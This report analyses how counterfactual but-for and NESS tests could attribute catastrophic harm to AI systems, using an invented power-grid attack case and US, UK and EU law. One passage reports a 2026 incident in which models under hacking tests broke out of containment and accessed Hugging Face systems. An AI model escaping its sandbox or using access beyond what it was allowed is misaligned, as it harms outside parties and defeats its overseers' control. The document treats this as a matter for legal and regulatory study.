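# Counterfactual necessity tests for attributing catastrophic harm to AI systems

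## Necessary, contributory and sufficient causes of a harm

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. A counterfactual necessity test is a way to determine whether a harm would still have happened without a particular factor, with the rest of the world unchanged. If it would not have, the harm depended on that factor. Courts apply this kind of test to stabbings and explosions, and developers and governments now face the same question about AI systems that play some part in a disaster. The question is hard to answer when the system was one of several that could have played the same part.

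In an invented example, the grid case, attackers use an AI system, model A, to break into the controls of a regional power grid and shut it down in winter. Heating fails and 60 people die. Whether model A was necessary for those deaths depends on facts that this description leaves out. Four variants of the case fill in those facts differently.

- V1: Nothing else could have supplied model A's help. No other model, manual or hired expert would have got the attackers in.
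- V2: Without A, the attackers would have used model B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and struck a week later.
- V3: Two teams disable the grid at the same moment, one using A and the other using B. Either attack alone would have sufficed.
- V4: Attackers use five models, A among them, and each model disables one of five substations. Any three failures cause the blackout.

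### Three ways of being a cause

A cause is necessary if the particular harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call the test for this the but-for test. A cause is sufficient if it is enough to bring the harm about. A cause is contributory if it played a part in bringing the harm about, whether or not the harm would have occurred without it.

A cause is sufficient only given certain background conditions. For example, an intrusion into a power grid would not cause anyone to freeze in July. In the grid case, the background includes the cold, the households' dependence on electric heating, and the attackers with their plans already made. Given this background, model A's help in V1 is both necessary and sufficient. If we instead count the attackers as a cause, A's help is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because in this scenario the model does nothing to the grid until someone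 directs it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats this as the ordinary case of concurrent causes, in which each factor is necessary and the factors are sufficient only together.

V2 is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the harm but an unused backup would otherwise have produced it. A's help was sufficient but not necessary, because B was available. B contributed nothing, however capable it was, because nobody ran it. The week's delay complicates this. A's help was not necessary for "a deadly blackout that winter", but it was for "the blackout of that particular night". Whether a cause is necessary depends on how the harm is described, and somebody has to choose the description. The verdicts on V2 below use the broad one and assume that a later blackout would have been just as deadly.

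V3 is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate and the harm would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent. Without A, B's team would still have brought down the grid, and vice versa. If only necessary causes counted as causes, neither attack would have caused the blackout, even though both succeeded.

V4 also fits that definition, but here A's help is not even sufficient, since one failed substation leaves the lights on. Five substations failed and three were enough for a blackout, so it would still have happened without A, or without A and one other model. Preventing it would have required removing at least three models. A is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, even though it contributed as much as each of the other four models and the blackout consisted entirely of their contributions.

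| Variant | Is A's help necessary? | Is it sufficient, given the background? | Is it contributory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1: no alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| V2: B in reserve | No | Yes | Yes |
| V3: two attacks at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| V4: any three of five | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the same for every variant, so an investigator who establishes that A played a part still does not know which variant happened. Finding that the harm would have occurred without A also does not show that A played no part.

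Courts faced these patterns long before AI systems existed. In the Anglo-American cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, judges impose liability for ordinary concurrent causes, simultaneous sufficient causes and "mixed" cases with the structure of V4. In preemption cases, they hold liable the party whose act caused the harm, but not the backup. A necessity test alone cannot explain these rulings. The best-known attempt to improve on it is the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions.

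### Factual cause and legal cause

Lawyers usually split causation into factual cause and legal cause. Factual cause concerns whether the harm depended on the act, and the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test for it. Legal cause, also called proximate cause, concerns whether the link between act and harm is the kind for which the law holds someone responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. She would not have died as she did without the stabbing, but whether the man legally caused her death is a separate question. Legal cause is less clearly defined than the but-for test. Judges speak of harms that are too remote, too freakish, unforeseeable or merely coincidental, and these phrases do not all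 apply to the same cases.

The most important limit on legal cause for AI is probably the doctrine of intervening human actors. A defendant escapes liability under it when a later person breaks the causal chain by acting voluntarily, with great culpability, and from motives the defendant did not supply. The attackers in the grid case seem to meet these conditions. A developer sued over V1 could therefore concede that the 60 deaths would not have happened without its model and still argue that the attackers' choice ends its responsibility. That argument would be much weaker if the model had attacked the grid without human direction.

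The factual and legal halves of the split overlap. Broadbent (2009) argues in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question, and that some doctrines in the "legal" half depend on factual concepts of causation. V2 gives some support to the first claim, because engineers can establish that the attackers would have struck a week later with model B, but not whether that later blackout counts as the same harm.

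### What a kind of system can do, and what this one did

General causation is about whether a type of system can cause a type of harm, while specific causation is about whether a particular system caused a particular harm. For example, whether smoking causes cancer is a general question, and whether hydrogen caused a particular explosion is a specific one.

There can be strong evidence that an AI model could cause a type of harm even when it is unclear whether one caused a particular instance. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding makes it credible that a model could help bring down a defended power grid, but it is not evidence that Astra or any other model contributed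 to a particular blackout.

In the grid case, the general answer is the same in all four variants, because models of this kind can clearly help people attack a grid. Only the specific answer differs. Inferring from a single event to the kind is easier than the reverse. One well-documented V1 would prove that such models can contribute to mass deaths, but even a long run of laboratory tests could not prove that V1 was what happened on a particular night. General evidence can still rule out a particular model, because if no model of A's type could have done what the attackers needed, A did not do it.

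### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

In this report, catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These figures come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies them to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA's archive copy, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

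Besides the size threshold, the statutory definition requires the incident to involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The 60 deaths in the grid case meet the size threshold, but people planned the attack and may have supervised every step, so the case might still fall outside the statute. The term "catastrophic harm" uses the statute's size threshold but not its conduct requirement.

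New York's threshold was originally higher. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the amended act uses California's figures. On deaths alone, the grid case would have fallen below the original threshold but meets the amended one. Illinois adopted the same figures in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois act and New York's amended act both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

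Companies do not always use the statutory scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses, omitting the serious injuries that count under SB 53. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy for the gravest risks, reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so sixty deaths would fall far below its threshold. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026.

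Counting the dead already involves a causal judgement. Suppose 15 of the 60 would have died in the cold spell even with the power on. Then the blackout was necessary for only 45 deaths, and on a strict count of necessary harm the incident falls below the threshold.

### Before release and after an incident

California law uses separate terms for the risk of catastrophic harm and for harm that has already occurred. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale above, which does not plainly require the model to be a necessary cause. A "critical safety incident" includes the harm that results when such a risk comes true. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it.

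Before release, a developer has to consider all the possible attackers, most of whom will never try anything, without knowing which variant it would face or whether any harm will occur. After an incident, the harm has occurred and the uncertainty is about what it depended on. The answers before release and after an incident can differ even if nobody made a mistake. A developer may correctly judge a blackout very unlikely and then see V1 happen. It may also correctly judge the risk high, and a blackout may follow in which the attackers never used its model.

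Developers, regulators and courts ask about necessity for different reasons:

- A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what protections. OpenAI commits itself to holding a model back if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring it down. If attackers could get the same help from B, as in V2, withholding A might delay an attack and prevent nothing.
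- A regulator has to decide what an incident report means. Under SB 53 the report must give the reasons why the event qualifies, so somebody at the company has to take an early view of the model's part in it. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from the point at which the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report. The reports also feed later policy. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, and many governments, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), will want such reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.
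- A court has to decide who pays. The New York and Illinois acts give victims no new right to sue, so the families of the 60 would have to rely on other law. In tort, each party that helped cause a harm can be liable for all of it, which means that the answer on causation may move the entire sum.

### Causation and blame

A cause need not be anyone's fault, although the but-for test appeals to lawyers partly because it seems to track whether a person's act made a difference to what happened, which matters to blame. The cold was a necessary cause of the deaths in V1, and nobody is to blame for the weather. Model A would be just as necessary even if its developer had tested it carefully and installed every reasonable safeguard, and unusually skilled attackers had still got through.

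A developer can also be at fault without having caused the harm. Suppose that in V2 the developer of model B released it without any safety testing, while A's developer took great care. B contributed nothing to the 60 deaths, but only because the attackers happened to use A first. A court awarding damages for those deaths would have no causal ground for holding B's developer liable, though a regulator deciding whose release practices need attention would have good reason to investigate it. The New York bill similarly leaves responsibility open, since a large developer that has reported an incident as involving its own model can still assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

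## The but-for test and the comparison world

An act passes the but-for test as a cause of a harm if both occurred and the harm would not have occurred without the act. Applying the test means comparing the actual world with a comparison world in which the act did not occur. Investigators can collect evidence only from the actual world, so they have to work out what would have happened in the comparison world.

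David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes such a claim true. In *Causation* (1973), he ranked possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. "Without model A's help there would have been no blackout" is true if some world with neither the help nor the blackout is closer to the actual world than any world where the blackout happens without the help. The blackout then depends counterfactually on the help. Lewis also counted as a cause anything connected to the effect by a chain of such dependences, so his theory admits some causes that fail the but-for test.

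The result of the but-for test depends heavily on what "closest" means. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis argued that the closest world normally matches actual history until shortly before the act, departs from it through a small local change, and then follows the usual laws of nature. Someone asking what would have happened if A had refused to help should therefore not infer from the refusal that the AI industry was more cautious or the attackers less determined. When A refuses, the attackers still have their plan and their money. In V2 they also still have model B, so A's help was not necessary there.

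The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968) is the usual legal example. Three night watchmen began vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic, and went to a hospital's casualty department. The doctor on duty did not examine them, and told them through a nurse to go home and call their own doctors. One of them, Barnett, died about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent. He then worked out what would have happened if Barnett had been examined, admitted and given an antidote, and concluded that the antidote would have come too late. Because Barnett would have died anyway, the negligence did not cause his death and the claim failed.

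The judge had to make three choices that the but-for test leaves open. He removed the doctor's refusal from the comparison world but kept the hospital. He replaced the refusal with ordinary competent care, rather than care from a doctor who suspected arsenic immediately. He defined the harm as Barnett's death, regardless of its exact time or manner. In an AI incident, any of these choices can reverse the test's result.

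### What to remove

Suppose model A had a filter meant to block requests for help with attacks on infrastructure, and the filter failed. An investigator could construct the comparison world by removing the model, its public release, one of its outputs, or the filter's failure.

| What the investigator removes | Necessary in V1 (no alternative)? | Necessary in V2 (B in reserve)? |
|---|---|---|
| A's existence | Yes | No, unless B was built from A |
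| A's public release | Yes, unless the attackers could have got A another way | No, unless B's developer relied on that release |
| One output | Usually not | No |
| The filter's failure | Yes, if a working filter would have stopped them | No |

The exceptions for V2 arise because developers can train one model on another's outputs. If B's developer trained it on A's outputs, B might be weaker or might not exist at all in a world where A never existed. The date of A's removal therefore matters. Removing A on the night of the attack leaves B in place, but removing it two years earlier may remove B too. Lewis's rule favors the later date, though a regulator reviewing the original decision to release A would have good reason to prefer the earlier one.

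V1 rules out any substitute for A, but it does not rule out other routes to A. The attackers might have stolen an unreleased model, or bribed someone at a company with early access. Some harms can also occur without a release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cancelling a public launch would not have prevented that, but stronger containment around the test might have.

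A single output will rarely pass the test. If A had not produced one piece of attack code, the attackers would have asked again, and A would probably have produced another that worked just as well. An investigator who checked each answer in the logs of V1 might conclude that no single answer was necessary, even though the attack could not have happened without A. Removing outputs one at a time is a bad way to judge a model's part in an attack that took many exchanges.

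The filter's failure is the closest parallel to *Barnett*. A working filter might have stopped the attackers, or it might only have delayed them for an hour until they found a phrasing that got through. If they would have got through anyway, the failure was not a but-for cause of the 60 deaths, just as the doctor's refusal was not a but-for cause of Barnett's death.

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to identify what the defendant did wrong, and the court constructs the comparison world by removing only that wrong. If the families say that A's developer should have repaired the filter, the comparison world contains A with a repaired filter. If they say that the developer should have tested A for this kind of misuse, they have to show what the tests would have found and that a careful developer would have acted on it. The court imagines a world where the attackers have no access to A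 only if the families say that releasing it at all was careless. If the developer did nothing careless, there is no wrong to remove, so a negligence claim fails in V1 even though the attack needed A.

Outside court, the comparison world should remove whatever someone could have decided differently. A developer considering a launch should compare it with a world without the launch, and engineers reviewing a failed filter should use a world in which the filter worked. Imagining that the model never existed addresses the broader question of whether anyone should have built such a system, which an incident report seldom has to settle.

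### What to put in its place

An investigator who removes something from the comparison world must also decide what replaces it. If A does not help the attackers, it might refuse, give a vague answer, or hand the request to a human reviewer, and the events of that night could differ depending on which it does.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this choice an explicit part of their definition of harm. They started from the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, which says that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. The usual wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing. The paper instead compares the action with a default action, which whoever is measuring the harm has to specify. The default might be a placebo when the action is giving a medicine, and would be standard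 clinical practice when it is a negligent medical decision.

In slightly simplified notation, the harm done by an action *a*, in circumstances *x* and with actual outcome *y*, is

*h* = Σ P(*y\** | *a, x, y*) × max{0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*)}

Here *y\** is an outcome that the default action might have produced, P is its probability given everything that actually happened, U measures how well off the person is, and the sum is over all possible values of *y\**. The "max" discards cases in which the person would have been no better off under the default, so benefits in some cases cannot cancel harm in others.

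Their medical example shows why the comparison matters. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% under both treatments, but they differ in how many patients they harm compared with no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because every patient who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

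A different default changes these figures. Suppose treatment 2 is already standard practice and the two treatments work independently of each other. Then 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. Under the earlier default, treatment 1 harmed nobody, even though the drug and the patients are the same in both comparisons.

The formula also gives graded answers for the grid case. If the default is that A refuses and each death counts as one unit of harm, the harm is 60 in V1 and zero in V2. If investigators think the attackers had an even chance of succeeding with B, the expected harm is 30. That estimate depends on a causal model of what the attackers would have done because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it is impossible to determine from outcome data alone what would have happened to the same people under a different action. The paper concentrates on one agent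 taking one action and leaves extensions to several agents to an appendix, so applying the formula to attackers who respond to a refusal goes beyond the basic version.

Suppose instead that the default is whatever a typical developer would have done. If every developer at the time was releasing models with equally weak filters, A's developer did no harm by this measure, even in V1. A default based on common practice therefore excuses carelessness when the whole industry shares it. Negligence law avoids this by comparing the defendant with a reasonable developer, who may be more careful than any real one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. Choosing a default is thus partly a judgement about how people ought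 to behave, which evidence about the attack cannot settle. The comparison also requires deciding which substitute tools the attackers should have.

### How finely to describe the harm

The verdict on V2 depends on how the harm is described. A's help was necessary for "these deaths on this night" but not for "60 deaths this winter".

If the harm is described very precisely, almost everything becomes necessary for it. Suppose a neighbor lent one of the victims a blanket, and because of it she died at 4:10 a.m. instead of 3:50. Her death at 4:10 would not have occurred without the blanket, so by that standard the blanket is a cause of her death, as are the electrician who tried to restore her heating and anything else that shifted the time by a minute. Lewis raised the same objection in a 1986 postscript to *Causation*, using the example of a man who eats a large dinner before taking poison.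 The full stomach slows the poison and so slightly changes the death, but nobody would list the dinner among its causes.

*Barnett* would also have been decided differently if the death had been described precisely. With proper care, William Barnett would have died in a hospital bed, perhaps with a drip in his arm, so the exact death he died did depend on the doctor's refusal. At the other extreme, the fact that Barnett died at some time depended on nobody's conduct, since everyone dies. A useful description lies between these extremes, and how precise it should be depends largely on the purpose of the inquiry.

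For deaths, lawyers mostly deal with this by treating an act that brings a death forward as a cause of it, so someone who shoots a dying patient has killed the patient. They don't treat an act that only postpones a death as a cause, so the blanket doesn't count as one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the same asymmetry in *Event Causation: The Counterfactual Analysis* (1987), using a forest that would have burned in May if the April rain had not kept it wet until June. The June fire would not have happened without the rain, yet it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused it.

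The time lost then affects the size of the award. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and died of the shock. The court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the wire had cost him almost no future earnings, and damages should reflect this. A week's delay in V2 could reduce damages in a similar way, although a court might be reluctant to lower a developer's liability because of a crime the attackers had not yet committed.

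The but-for test can also give different results depending on whether it is applied to the number of deaths or to each victim. Suppose the later blackout in V2 would also have killed 60 people, but only 40 of the same ones. The other 20 actual victims would have survived the winter, because they would have been staying with relatives that week or would have bought a gas heater by then, and 20 different people would have died. The 40 who would have died in either blackout lost a week of life. A regulator counting deaths would conclude that A made no difference. But each family sues over a particular person, so a court could find that A's help was necessary for 20 of the deaths.

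### The European Commission's wording

European officials have drafted a version of the but-for test specifically for AI. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This legal category includes some systems used in hiring, credit and medicine. An incident or malfunction of a system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or certain other harms.

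Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident or malfunction "leads to" harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The test, in an awkwardly worded parenthesis, also covers cases where the harm would have been reasonably likely, or more probable, not to occur. The link can be indirect. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers.

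The draft settles an open choice by removing the incident or malfunction and leaving the system in place. Article 73 itself refers to a causal link with "the AI system", which could support removing the whole system instead. The draft does not specify what should replace the malfunction, but presumably it is a system that performs as documented. The draft also limits causation to the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors or wrong use.

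On V2, the verdict depends on the phrase "in its concrete form". If the malfunction is the filter's failure, it counts as causal, because with a working filter the attackers would have struck a week later and the blackout of that particular night would not have happened. The broad description gives the opposite verdict. V2's result suits a reporting duty, since a regulator would want to know about a failed filter whether or not the attackers had another model in reserve, and the provider should not be able to avoid reporting it by pointing to B.

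V3 is harder because the team using B disabled the grid at the same moment, so a working filter on A would not have changed when the lights went out or who died. On a natural reading, neither model's failure was causal and neither provider had to report. Accepting probability instead of certainty does not help, because the harm would almost certainly have occurred anyway. Someone could reply that the concrete form of the harm includes how it came about, so a blackout caused by two attacks differs from a blackout caused by one. Both failures then pass the test, but only because the description of the harm already includes its causes, and by that method anything that contributed would be necessary.

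During the consultation, Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* raised a related complaint that the draft focuses on single failures of single systems and assumes a one-to-one relation between cause and harm, while some of the gravest risks come from several systems interacting. The draft's wording does not strictly require a single cause, because two malfunctions can each be necessary for the same harm. But the complaint does hold for V3 and V4, where each model's contribution was redundant.

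Model A would probably fall outside this guidance. The European Commission's draft excludes reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Developers submit those reports to the Commission's AI Office under Article 55. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Even for a high-risk system that helps run an electricity grid, the draft would require reports under Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require reports of blackouts.

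The guidance was due by August 2, 2025. The European Commission published a draft on September 26 and accepted comments until November 7 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). When the Commission proposed amendments to the Act later that year, it still listed the guidance as under preparation, and it does not appear to have issued a final version since.

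The duty's starting date has also become less clear. Article 73 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. On a literal reading, the reporting duty has therefore applied since August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

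### Proof and the default rule

People applying the same but-for test can need very different amounts of evidence. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. A prosecutor has to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. Reporting duties require much less evidence. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report an incident once it has established a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects one. A provider can therefore be right to report an incident that a court later finds its system did not cause.

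The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is missing. Barnett's widow had to show that proper treatment would have saved him. The families in the grid case would have to show that the attackers would have failed without A, and the best evidence of this is in the attackers' memories and on their laptops. A developer that kept no records of how its model was used would perversely benefit, because the families would have less evidence.

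Courts occasionally correct for this. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. No one saw it happen. The California Supreme Court reasoned that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, and required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A similar argument could apply to a missing safeguard that would have logged the attackers' requests. Article 73 protects the evidence more directly. It forbids a provider to alter the system, without first telling the authorities, in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives changes to log files as an example.

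Courts keep the but-for test as their default despite these difficulties, partly because most cases don't raise them. Usually there is one breach, an obvious alternative to it and no rival cause, and the test quickly rules out carelessness that made no difference. For example, an expired driving license does not cause a crash that a licensed driver would also have had.

A stronger reason is that damages are meant to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the wrong, so a court has to construct the comparison world anyway to decide how much to award. If the claimant is no better off in that world, there is normally no loss to compensate. The claim would pass a looser test of causation, but the court would face the same question when it calculated damages.

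The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, defines factual cause by the but-for test. It adds a separate rule for harms like the one in V3, where either of two acts alone would have caused the harm, so the but-for test would excuse both.

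## Harms with more than one sufficient cause

In V3, where two teams disable the grid at the same moment, neither attack passes the but-for test, because the other would have caused the blackout anyway. The winter cold does pass, so an investigator using only this test would have to attribute the 60 deaths to the weather and not to either attack. The same problem arises in V4, where none of the five models passes.

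Removing both attacks together solves this problem, but if investigators can group factors freely, they can make almost anything part of a cause. Without the two attacks, the lights would have stayed on, so the pair was necessary for the blackout even though neither attack was necessary alone. Suppose investigators add to the group a song that was playing in the control room. Removing the whole group would still prevent the blackout, so the song would count as part of the cause too. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) raised this objection to a leading American treatise's grouping test. A better test would have to count both attacks as causes and exclude irrelevant factors such as the song.

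### The NESS test

The best-known repair to the necessity test starts from the conditions that were sufficient for the harm. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the main idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), drawing on David Hume and John Stuart Mill. From Hume they took the view that calling one event the cause of another means applying a general law that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions are all present. The law should list only the conditions needed to make the set sufficient. Mill added that different sets of conditions may each be sufficient for the same result, even on a single occasion.

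The philosopher J.L. Mackie developed a similar idea in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient to burn the house down by itself, because there also had to be flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The set was not necessary, because a dropped cigarette could also have started a fire. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

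Richard Wright, an American law professor, turned this idea into a test for courts in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An investigator chooses a set of conditions that all existed and were together enough to cause the harm, then removes one and checks whether the rest would still have been enough. If not, the removed condition is a cause, even if other sufficient sets also existed.

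For V3, the investigator can choose a set containing A's attack, the weaknesses in the grid's controls, the households' electric heating and the cold, which together were enough to kill the 60 people. B's attack is not in the set, so without A's attack the remaining conditions would not have been enough to kill anyone. A's help is therefore a cause. B's help is also a cause, by the same reasoning with B's attack in place of A's. The song is not a cause, because any sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it.

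V4 needs a larger set. Any three failed substations cause a blackout, so the investigator combines A's substation with two of the others. Without A's, only two have failed and there is no blackout, so A is a cause. The investigator could have used any of six such sets, one for each pair of the other four models. The same reasoning makes each of the other models a cause.

In V2, A's help is a cause because it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. B is not a cause, because every condition in the set must actually have existed, and a set containing B would be sufficient only if the attackers had run B, which they never did. Unlike the but-for test's result for V2, this result does not depend on describing the harm as the blackout of one particular night.

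Hart and Honoré might not have applied the test to A. Wright notes that they would not use it for people's reasons for acting, or where someone merely gave another person an opportunity to act. A's developer could say that the model gave the attackers only an opportunity. Wright dropped these restrictions because he thought they confused what contributed to a harm with who should be held responsible for it. In his version, A's help is a cause, but A's developer can still argue at a later stage that only the attackers should be liable.

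### The two-fires cases and *FCA v Arch*

American courts held people liable for harm that their conduct was not necessary to cause long before the test had a name. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920) and *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire for which a railroad was responsible merged with another fire and destroyed the claimant's property. Both courts held the railroad liable. In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), two motorcyclists rode noisily past a horse-drawn wagon at the same moment, one on each side, and the horse bolted. The court held both liable, although either alone might have been enough to frighten the horse.

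*Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904) is closer to V4. Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek in New York, and the stench made land downstream unusable. Each owner's share was too small to harm anyone by itself, but the court concluded that all of them had caused the injury. If it took the waste of 15 mills to make the land unusable, for example, each mill was a necessary element of a sufficient set made up of itself and 14 others.

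The American Law Institute wrote part of this case law into its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which made an exception to the but-for test for two "actively operating" forces, each sufficient by itself to cause the harm. Wright found several faults in the wording. If one fire burns down a house before a second fire reaches it, the exception does not apply, because the second fire was never actually sufficient. The first fire then fails the but-for test, because the second would have burned the house anyway. Read literally, the rule therefore treats neither fire as a cause.

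The exception also left out passive conditions. In Wright's example, a chain built to hold 200 pounds has rusted until it can hold only 150, and someone hangs 220 pounds from it. The overload would have broken a sound chain, and the rusty chain would have broken under a permitted load. Rust is not an active force, so under the rule neither the poor maintenance nor the overloading caused the break. A failed filter on an AI model is more like the rust than like a fire. The exception did not cover *Warren* either, because no mill's sewage was sufficient on its own.

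Section 27 of the Restatement (Third), its separate rule for harms like the one in V3, no longer requires forces and covers acts in general. V4 falls outside the section's wording because one failed substation would not cause a blackout, but the official commentary extends the rule to such cases. In the commentary's example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. One person could not have moved the car but any two could, so all three are causes.

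The UK Supreme Court considered a much larger case of this kind in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Many British businesses had insurance against losses caused by an infectious disease near their premises, often within 25 miles. When the government imposed national restrictions in response to Covid-19 in March 2020, their insurers refused to pay. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the Covid-19 cases within 25 miles of any one business, so those cases had not caused its losses.

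The judges accepted that keeping a single circle free of the disease would probably not have changed the national response. But about 20 such circles cover most of England, and on the insurers' reasoning the cases inside each would have caused nothing. The court held that every case that had occurred by the date of a restriction was a separate and equally effective cause of it. A business had to prove only that at least one of those cases was inside its circle. In one of the court's examples, adapted from work by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, 20 people push a bus off a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The judges said it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's pushing destroyed the bus.

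This is strong support for treating each model in V4 as a cause, but it comes from insurance law. The UK Supreme Court based its decision on what the policies were meant to cover, so a judge hearing a negligence claim against an AI developer could follow the reasoning but would not be bound by the result. The judges also said that in the vast majority of cases, an event that made no difference to the outcome was not a cause. In their view, the but-for test's main weakness is that far too many events pass it, such as the decision to build a ship that later sinks.

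### Objections to NESS

NESS also counts a great many things as causes, including very small contributions. Suppose the grid fails once attackers have cut off 300 megawatts of supply. A's team cuts off 400, which is enough on its own, and B's team cuts off 20 at the same time. NESS still counts B's help as a cause. Since A's team cut off 400 megawatts, it is also true that it cut off at least 280. A loss of at least 280 is sufficient only when B's 20 is added, so B's help was a necessary element of a sufficient set.

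Wright used this method on polluters who discharged unequal amounts. He denied that it was a verbal trick, since "at least" so much pollution accurately describes what happened. He accepted that even the smallest contribution counts as a cause, and thought trivial ones should be excused later, when legal responsibility is decided. Some scholars would exclude them earlier. For example, they refuse to call a teaspoon of water a cause of the flood it joins. Wright's position is consistent, but a regulator that required a report whenever a model was a NESS cause would receive many reports about models that had barely contributed.

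A deeper objection is that an effect can be logically sufficient for its cause. Suppose a hospital's generators start only when the grid fails. If the generators are running, the grid must have failed, so their running is logically sufficient for the blackout even though it did not cause the blackout. To exclude the generators, the test has to count only sufficiency that runs from cause to effect, but then it seems to assume the idea of causation it was supposed to explain.

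As Beckers (2020) describes it in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Wright replied by distinguishing causal sufficiency from logical sufficiency. A set is causally sufficient if it meets every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the harm. Such laws come from observation and experiment, and they run only from cause to effect, which rules out the generators. NESS therefore applies general causal knowledge to a particular event and does not explain causation in terms of anything simpler.

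That is manageable for the physical half of the grid case, because engineers know how many substations a grid can lose. The human half is harder, because no established law predicts whether people with a given level of skill and a given amount of help from a model will succeed in breaking into a control system. An investigator can therefore write down the set that contains A's help but cannot be confident that the set was sufficient.

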